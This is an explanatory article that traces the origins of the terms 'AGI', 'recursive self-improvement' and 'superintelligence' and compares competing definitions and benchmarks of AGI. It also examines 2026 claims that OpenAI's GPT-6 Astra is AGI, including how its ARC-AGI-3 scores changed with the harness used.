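# What "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement" mean, and how they are confused with current AI tools

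## What are the three claims, and where did their terms come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) usually means a process in which AI improves AI over successive generations, each one better at improving the next. Both terms are older than today's chatbots and coding assistants, and for a long time they described things nobody had built. In 2026 executives and journalists use them alongside news about ordinary software tools, and a listener cannot always tell whether the speaker means AGI, RSI or one of those tools.

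Someone who says "AI now builds AI", a sentence typical of the year, may mean one of three things. The first is that engineers at an AI company use AI to write code. AI is then a productivity tool that raises the output of people who set the goals and judge the results. The second is that such tools are speeding up the whole field. This is AI-driven acceleration, the part of any speedup in AI progress that comes from using AI in AI research. The third is that an AI system designs its own successor without any human work, which is recursive self-improvement in the strongest sense.

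Any of these can be true while the others are false. An excellent tool may double the code an engineer writes without speeding up research, because experiments can still take just as long to finish. Research can speed up while a person approves every step. An AI could also design its successors alone, but slowly. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a dated list of quotations, includes a term for this case from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra: "adequacy", the point at which machines can only just keep a sector producing without people. An AI laboratory at that point would be fully autonomous and quite possibly slower than its human competitors.

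Listeners tend to combine the claim about unaided design with another, that AI is or soon will be generally intelligent. The first claim doesn't require the second, since an AI that could design its successor might be poor at most other work. But the people who coined the terms combined the two claims, and much of the present confusion comes from how they did it.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to the seed AI

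In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965), a former colleague of Alan Turing, imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He favoured building one, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

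In Good's argument, the machine can improve on itself because it already beats people at everything. Good also assumed that a cleverer designer would keep finding worthwhile improvements. In a 2010 passage that Cunningham reproduces, the philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit as the "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Someone who thinks improvements get harder to find can accept the rest of Good's reasoning and still reject the intelligence explosion.

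Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, put the starting point lower. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of November 1999, he said that he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or is clever enough to create nanotechnology. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a community site for discussion of rationality and AI, adds that the program might begin with minimal intelligence and that it works without human intervention.

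Cunningham's earliest quotation for "recursive self-improvement" comes from a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2007. The phrase originally had a narrow meaning, which was one system improving its own code without help. Yudkowsky wrote that the true form would appear only after the AI had achieved general intelligence.

The phrase then spread. In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias about how likely a sudden takeoff was. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* summarises the exchange. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cunningham observes that most terms in this literature are used only by their inventor, and that "recursive self-improvement" is among the few that became shared vocabulary.

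The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic used the phrase for an AI system that could develop its own successor fully autonomously, and said that no such system existed yet. The same month Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI laboratories themselves become more productive and the gains compound. The prosaic version is close to AI-driven acceleration, and people may still be running the laboratories. The phrase therefore now covers two of the readings of "AI now builds AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew a similar distinction in a June 2025 essay quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. He wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he said was not the same as an AI updating its own code autonomously. Critics such as Salvaggio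 (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, no longer find it clear what the "self" in the phrase refers to.

The term "singularity" has a separate origin. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge used it in 1993 for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the old ways of predicting the future useless. Recursive self-improvement is one mechanism that might produce that outcome.

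### How AGI got its name

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a nanotechnology conference and warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He needed a term for AI that could run a war economy without people. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over essentially any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He also thought that such systems, at human level, would likely work as engineers on their own improvement, so AGI was linked to self-improvement from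 the term's earliest known use.

Gubrud had little to do with the term's later spread. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that he and fellow researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 and needed a title. They had been calling it "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later, when someone pointed him to it.

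One of those alternatives was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly rude name for a program like Deep Blue, which was very strong at chess. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the hypothesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) said they were naming a body of work that had not had a name. They loosely described AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was built. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", meaning programs for single tasks such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases, and conceded that general intelligence was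 "not a fully well-defined term".

They also considered "human-level intelligence" but rejected it. They argued that human abilities vary so much from task to task that nobody could say what "human level" means for a machine designed very differently. The same objection would apply to the usual definition of AGI today, "roughly human-level" AI. The same volume contains Yudkowsky's 2007 chapter and one by Jürgen Schmidhuber on programs that rewrite themselves, so its readers would have encountered AGI and self-improving AI as parts of a single research programme.

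The AGI programme was small. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as the name used by researchers who persisted through a lean period for the field in the 1990s, when, as Goertzel remembers it, anyone who talked about thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, explains the name as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, which seemed to the people who adopted it to have lost sight of the field's first goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the name as "a pejorative", because it implied that everyone outside the group was working on trivial things. She points out that some of the narrow work later helped advance machine intelligence. Both accounts may be right, since a name that states one group's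 goal can also imply that everyone else's goals are smaller.

Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and in 2023 Microsoft researchers announced that they saw "sparks" of it in the language model GPT-4. Mitchell notes that as robots kept failing at simple physical jobs, common definitions dropped the physical world, including Gubrud's mine and factory. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. By then the term was also helping companies raise money, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who doubts that general intelligence exists in people or machines, calls it "a very good marketing slogan".

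### Breadth, level, superintelligence and consciousness

Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing breadth, the range of problems a system can handle, with level, how well it handles them, usually in comparison with people. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The language models were barely articulate but broader, since a user could ask them for almost anything that words can express. Improving the calculator's arithmetic would raise its level without making it more general.

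Even a spectacular record in one field is therefore little evidence of generality, and a system that attempts everything may do all of it badly. Anyone who says whether a machine is AGI has to pick a threshold for both breadth and level of performance, but speakers often mention only one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. His standard requires great breadth but not a high level of performance. People who deny that far more capable systems are AGI often want a higher level, though some also doubt the systems' breadth.

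Breadth is harder to measure than performance. Researchers can compare a machine's score at chess with a person's, but they have no agreed way to count kinds of problem. When Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale in 2023 that graded performance and generality separately, Scientific American noted that they had not said how many tasks a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow. Goertzel says that no real intelligence is totally general, so generality is a matter of degree.

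Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most or all intellectual work, which puts it well beyond AGI. Good's ultraintelligent machine would qualify. For Chalmers, a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The early AGI researchers expected machines to progress from AGI to superintelligence because, as Goertzel told Musser, "the human level is an arbitrary point".

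Gubrud gave a reason to think superintelligence might soon follow AGI. A machine with human reasoning would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling, so merely reproducing human intelligence was "probably to surpass human capability". This is a serious argument, and it may explain why so many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. But it makes sense only if the two are different things. Someone persuaded that AGI has arrived, on a modest definition, still doesn't know whether superintelligence has.

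A system is conscious if it has experiences, that is, if there is something it feels like to be that system. A high score on any test of ability doesn't settle whether it is. Agüera y Arcas finds that some people who ask about AGI really want to know whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. The people who introduced these terms mostly tried to keep that question out. Gubrud said that his systems need not be conscious. Yudkowsky required a seed AI to be self-aware, but only in the sense that it could model itself, and he explicitly excluded felt experience. Goertzel's second complaint about the term "strong AI" was that it brought in the philosophers' question about minds.

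### Equivocation and the motte-and-bailey

Words with this much history make certain mistakes easy. One is equivocation, which means using one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. For example, suppose a doctor tells a man to eat light food. The man reasons that sponge cake is light, so his doctor would approve of it. Both premises are true, but "light" means low in calories in the doctor's advice and airy in the description of the cake.

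An argument about AI can have the same form: AI now builds AI; a system that builds its own successor is recursively self-improving; therefore recursive self-improvement has begun. The conclusion doesn't follow if "builds" means writing code at an engineer's request in the first premise and doing the entire job of design in the second. The conclusion might still be true, but it would need other support.

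In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one after the challenge has passed. The name comes from a medieval castle with a pleasant but poorly defended courtyard (the bailey) beside a cramped but secure tower on a mound (the motte). Suppose a woman tells her friends that a herbal tea cures colds. When one of them objects, she says she only meant that a hot drink is soothing when you are ill, which nobody disputes. After the friend goes home, the woman soon starts recommending the tea as a cure again.

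A critic can show equivocation from the text of one argument, but showing a motte-and-bailey requires a record of what the same speaker said before, during and after the challenge, which is harder to find. Two executives who define AGI differently have not committed a motte-and-bailey, and neither has a researcher who gives up a bold claim and stays with the modest one. It is also legitimate to argue openly from a modest claim to a bold one. Someone might say that AI tools are speeding up research, and then give reasons to expect that faster research will produce machines that need no researchers. Even if the reasons are weak, this person has made neither error, because the reasons are stated and others can examine them.

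## How do the main definitions of AGI differ?

Short definitions of AGI leave a lot unspecified. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) cite this alongside similar phrases from Microsoft and OpenAI, and point out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. These definitions also don't specify which tasks count, or how much time and help the machine may have.

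Longer definitions fill in these details differently, so they measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts them by what each counts as an achievement, such as output on tasks, replacement of paid labour, a profile of mental abilities, or efficient learning. A system's result on one of these may be a poor predictor of its result on another. It helps to know what each definition measures, whom it compares the machine with, and what result would count as a pass, but several definitions leave at least one of these unspecified.

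### Achieving goals in many environments

The most mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They called their measure "universal intelligence" and gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing an action based on what has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments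 count for much more than complex ones. Σ adds up the reward times the weight for every environment a computer could simulate.

Suppose there were only two environments, one 10 bits long with a weight of 1/1,024 and one 13 bits long with a weight of 1/8,192. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other scores about 0.0009. An agent with those results swapped scores about 0.0002, less than a quarter as much.

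Nobody can calculate the full score for a real system. The sum runs over infinitely many environments, and no general method exists for finding the weights. Finding a weight requires identifying the shortest program that simulates the environment, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. Researchers can only approximate the score, by sampling environments and estimating their complexity.

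The weights do answer one common objection to the idea of general intelligence. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, argues that no system could solve every possible problem, and cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem. The theorem is roughly that no method beats any other on average when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so a method that suits those environments scores higher on average than one that doesn't.

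Universal intelligence doesn't compare agents with people. Fletcher and Khan see this as an advantage because it doesn't tie intelligence to human likeness. It places every agent on a scale, but Legg and Hutter didn't say where on that scale an agent becomes an AGI. The formula also ignores how long an agent takes to think, so an extremely slow agent can score as well as a quick one. The AI researcher Pei Wang's 2019 definition accounts for limits like time by describing intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources.

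### Learning from few examples

Also in 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data, and that this skill is little evidence that the system can cope with anything new. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. If two students get the same mark in a Spanish exam, one after 30 hours of study and the other after 3,000, his definition makes the first more intelligent, provided neither knew a related language beforehand.

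Chollet turned the idea into a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the early versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Solvers are compared with ordinary people, who find the puzzles easy. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private problems in the second version. Newer models have done far better on ARC tests.

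Critics say that the tests may measure skill at one kind of puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and that people find them easy, so a failure must reveal a real gap. That is a reasonable answer about failure, but a system could do well on the grid puzzles and still learn slowly elsewhere. Chollet's definition concerns the rate of learning across all kinds of tasks, and a high score on ARC-AGI is evidence of that rate in one narrow area. The definition also has no threshold, and the tests change. Aguilera Briones notes that scores on the first and second versions are not directly comparable.

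### Doing economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The test is how well AI does jobs compared with the people who do them now. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes passing this test to mean that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. This definition is appealing partly because it tracks AI's effect on work, which most people care about.

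Togelius objects to definitions of this kind on historical grounds. In the most defensible version he can construct, AGI is a system that can do a large majority, say 90%, of economically important tasks, excluding those that involve handling physical things. It would need very little instruction and would compete with an average professional on quality, speed and cost. He argues that even this version fails, because technology determines which tasks are economically important. Highly trained monks copied books by hand until the printing press did it faster. Desktop publishing ended typesetting as a job, and nobody now makes a living by checking spelling. Each time machines took over the valuable work, people found other work to do. Togelius concludes that, taken literally, the definition means "we have reached AGI several times in the history of civilization".

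He considers two ways to repair the definition. One is to use the list of tasks as it stood on a set date, such as January 2025. He accepts that this is a workable definition, but AGI would then mean something else a year later. The other is to require that the system can also do every task that becomes valuable in future. Nobody could test that without waiting decades, since we don't know what people will pay for once machines do today's work.

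Togelius makes this objection to his own 90% version and does not mention the charter, to which it applies less well. A printing press is not "highly autonomous", because printers had to run it, and no single invention took over most of an era's work. Many machines did so together, over generations. So it is a stretch to say that the charter's AGI has already existed. But the charter has no date in it, and the question of whose list of jobs counts is still open. Some forecasters do fix a date. Aguilera Briones describes a common threshold of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, judged by whether machines could fill them and not by whether employers have let them. Such a definition may be ephemeral, as Togelius complains, but a fixed list of jobs could be useful in the same way as the basket of goods, fixed in a base year, that statisticians use to measure inflation.

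Another objection to the economic definition is that it doesn't require generality. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, imagines replacing every job one at a time, each with its own specialised system. That would transform the economy and satisfy a definition based on jobs, though none of the systems could do anything outside its own trade. Conversely, a system could match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for the results, without meeting that definition. The economic definition is therefore a poor guide to how a system's thinking compares with a human's, though it may be the right one for planning unemployment insurance. Marcus is harsher about a reported later proposal to define AGI by profits alone, saying the iPhone would have met that standard long ago.

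Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI and has suggested a more testable definition. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer tries it out and decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

### Grading depth and breadth separately

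"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaces the single threshold with separate grades for breadth and depth. Depth is how well a system performs, and its levels, from lowest to highest, are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman".

A "competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile of the same group. Todd defends comparing AI with skilled people by arguing that employers don't hire at random. Many models can beat a randomly chosen person at organic chemistry, but any chemist can do that too. The tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as planning and judging one's own work. The researchers graded autonomy on a separate scale, so a system doesn't have to act independently to count as AGI.

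Aguilera Briones reads "competent AGI" as the level closest to what most people had meant by "AGI". Whether a particular system has reached it is still hard to say, because the DeepMind researchers described what a good set of tests would look like but did not supply one, or say how many tasks make a system general. The scale does let people who disagree describe a system more precisely, for example as "superhuman at depth, but narrow" instead of just "not AGI".

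### Being reliable

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, says an AGI must be flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person. He settled on this definition in May 2023 after talking to Goertzel and Legg, and says both approved it. Legg has therefore authored or approved three quite different definitions of general intelligence.

Reliability is the part of the definition that does most to exclude existing systems. When Marcus wrote, leading models could write fluent biographies but sometimes invented facts, and they could play chess but sometimes made illegal moves. An average score hides such failures, which add up in long tasks. If a system gets each step of a twenty-step job right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it will finish the whole job without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

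Marcus gives no figure for how reliable an AGI must be, and people make mistakes too. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did draw up sample tests for a bet that Marcus offered to Elon Musk. An AGI should be able to explain the characters' motives and the plot twists after watching a film or reading a novel, and work as a competent cook in a kitchen it has never seen. A harder test is to convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The cooking test requires physical skills, which most of the recent definitions leave out.

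### A score from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to make AGI measurable. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his 32 co-authors include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its AGI Score runs from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI.

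To decide what to test, they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. For over a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as working memory. The top layer is *g*, or general intelligence, a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

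Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from the theory and weighted each at 10%. They then scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4% | 10% |
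| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an abstract pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick first seen two days earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
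| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal as soon as it appears | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks have explicit pass marks. A model gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two subjects in America's Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit. For logical deduction, it has to reach the human level of 86% on a set of puzzles. For finding patterns, the researchers wrote two private sets of Raven's matrices, a classic test in which you choose the missing piece of an abstract design, and presented them both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. A model below the average person gets nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets half marks, and one above that gets full marks. Both models failed the test for not inventing facts, which requires a model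 to give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions without using a search engine.

The zeros come from the memory storage tests, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 retained essentially nothing. The tester must begin a new session, turn off outside tools, and wait until the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Then the tester asks it to recall a phone number, the plot of a short story or the name that went with a face. In everyday use, people work around this memory problem by pasting the information the model needs into its context window, the stretch of text it can consult at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. A large context window can hold a whole software project, but they argue it won't scale to weeks of accumulated experience.

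"A Definition of AGI" separates AGI from related ideas, such as an AI that can run the whole of AI research without people. That kind of AI may arrive before or after AGI. The paper also says that its score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict how many jobs AI will take.

Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than an automatic exam, and they expect different graders to reach somewhat different total scores. A score of 100% demands more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, including strong performance in competition mathematics, undergraduate probability, pattern puzzles and musical judgment. The researchers concede that it describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not simply someone with a degree, so many graduates would presumably score below 100%.

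### Two systems with the same total

Because the score is a sum, two systems can get the same total despite differences that matter for almost any practical purpose. A system with full marks in seven domains and zero in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed scores 70%. So does a system with 7 points out of 10 in every domain. The first can write a superb legal opinion, but it works slowly, sometimes invents cases, and won't remember the client the next day. The second writes a mediocre opinion, but it will remember most of what the client said and may do better next time.

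Hendrycks and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory and would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing the whole profile, not just the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that the total itself should change. An arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas in a person or an engine the weakest part often limits the whole. There are other kinds of average. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero drags the result to zero. The harmonic mean is harsher still on low scores. Fourati computes a whole range of averages between the arithmetic and the harmonic, and then takes the average of those. On his measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He gives the original total for GPT-5 as 58%, not 57%.)

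The All-rounder keeps its 70% under Fourati's formula, because every kind of average of ten equal numbers is the same. The Expert drops to just over 20%. A drop seems right, but its size depends on Fourati's choices, such as which averages to include. A system with perfect marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get less than 40%, which many people will find too severe. Fourati argues that his figure for GPT-5 is more faithful because it is closer to that model's 10% to 18% on the second ARC-AGI test. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and neither test gives a reason to expect them to agree.

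In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) raises a separate objection to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can't build on experience, so the two failures shouldn't lower the score equally. He would weight each ability by how closely it tracks *g* in people, adjusted for which abilities depend on others. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

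Reynolds's weights work against his own objection because they count memory storage for less than equal weights do. They raise GPT-5's published score from 57% to about 64%, although its memory score is still zero. The lopsided Expert rises to 80%, and the balanced All-rounder stays at 70%. Reynolds's correction therefore favours the lopsided system, while Fourati's favours the balanced one, even though both objected that the original score is too generous to systems with no memory. Reynolds calls his weights a starting point and wants laboratories to report both versions of the score.

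The reason for giving reasoning tests extra weight is that they predict people's performance on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this pattern doesn't necessarily hold in AI systems, so they chose equal weights to express agnosticism about which abilities matter most. Reynolds answers that equal weighting isn't neutral, since it amounts to a strong claim that everything matters equally. He is right, but human data may be no better a guide to what matters in a machine. Reynolds also proposes experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others, and these would help.

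Reynolds also objects that the tests measure a model at a single point in time. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow. He suggests repeating the tests after delays and under altered conditions to see whether the pattern of scores across domains stays the same, whether the system retains what it was taught, and whether it corrects its own errors. The memory storage tests already include a delay, so the objection applies more strongly to the other nine domains.

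### Do human tests work on machines?

Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Human abilities go together, so a psychologist can infer a good deal from a few tests. Someone who can solve hard logic puzzles can almost certainly also remember a name until the next day, whereas GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and none for memory storage. Aguilera Briones argues that a century of work on human subjects shows that the tests are reproducible, but that separate evidence is needed to show that a given score means the same thing in an AI system.

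Togelius doubts the human measure as well. He thinks the psychologists' "general intelligence" is only a statistical summary of tests they invented, and that different tests would have produced a different summary. This objection has little force against Hendrycks and colleagues, who never calculate *g* for a machine. They use the theory as a checklist, to avoid leaving out large areas of cognition or picking only the areas in which AI does well. But his objection does mean that a "general intelligence" score for an AI is a different kind of number from a person's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) makes the related point that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to psychology, which already had a definition of it.

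Hendrycks and colleagues also admit that their sample questions are in English and reflect particular cultures, and that they left out physical skill on purpose. Fletcher and Khan would add that test questions are well defined, whereas people often show intelligence when goals conflict and nobody has explained the rules. No list of ten domains fully captures that. Still, a checklist that psychologists wrote long before current models existed is harder to rig than one written by someone who already knows what the models can do.

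The published scores are also getting old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the project still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score describes a model from 2025, so it doesn't represent the current state of AI. Todd guessed that a later model, GPT-5.4, would score higher, especially on memory, if its developers equipped it to work as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. He also suspected that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

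### One system, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones tested a typical claim against the competing definitions, that the generative AI of 2023 to 2025 was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass under a definition that counts only performance at chosen tasks. It failed under the ten-domain score and Chollet's definition, and the DeepMind researchers had rated such systems no higher than "emerging". The economic definition could not be applied without evidence about jobs. The phrase "well-educated adult" made the claim sound stricter than it was, because Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require matching such an adult across the whole profile. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise is an illustration and not a validated result.

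People can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose a company sells a system called Clerk, which does office work without supervision and does it better than the people now paid to do it. Its makers trained it on millions of records of such work. In this example, office work makes up most of the value of all paid work. Clerk needs thousands of examples to learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, while a person needs three. It also forgets everything at the end of each session and makes up a fact a few times a day.

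| Definition | Is Clerk AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No verdict | Nobody can compute its score, and there is no pass mark |
| Learning efficiency | No | It needs far more examples than a person does |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | It works autonomously and outperforms people at most economically valuable work |
| Levels of AGI | Disputed | It beats the median skilled worker in an office, but nobody has fixed how many other tasks it must do |
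| Reliability | No | It invents facts more often than a careful person would |
| Ten-domain AGI Score | No | A zero for memory storage limits it to 90% at most |

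## Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train the model.

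The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Brockman, the more cautious of the two, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next model would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is partly a prediction about how people will use the word. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials.

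Huang had already declared AGI in March of that year, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang answered that "we've achieved AGI", and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Nvidia has also defined AGI as top-tier scores on professional exams. In September Huang named no standard. He also had an interest in the answer. The Next Web (2026) observes that he sold the chips and was replying to the man whose company built OpenAI's campus. His claim could still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

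### One model, two scores

The most discussed evidence is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests of learning. Earlier versions used still grids, but this one uses small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says that people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the number people need, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the player finished 60% of the games.

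ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between them is the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use, what it retains between requests and how it handles a long history. A language model works only from the text and stored state it receives with each request, so the harness strongly affects what information the model has about its earlier steps.

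ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes from one move to the next, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. A person playing this way would have to learn an unfamiliar game from her own notes, with no memory of what she had been thinking a moment earlier. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long, which is called compaction.

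OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of thinking. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

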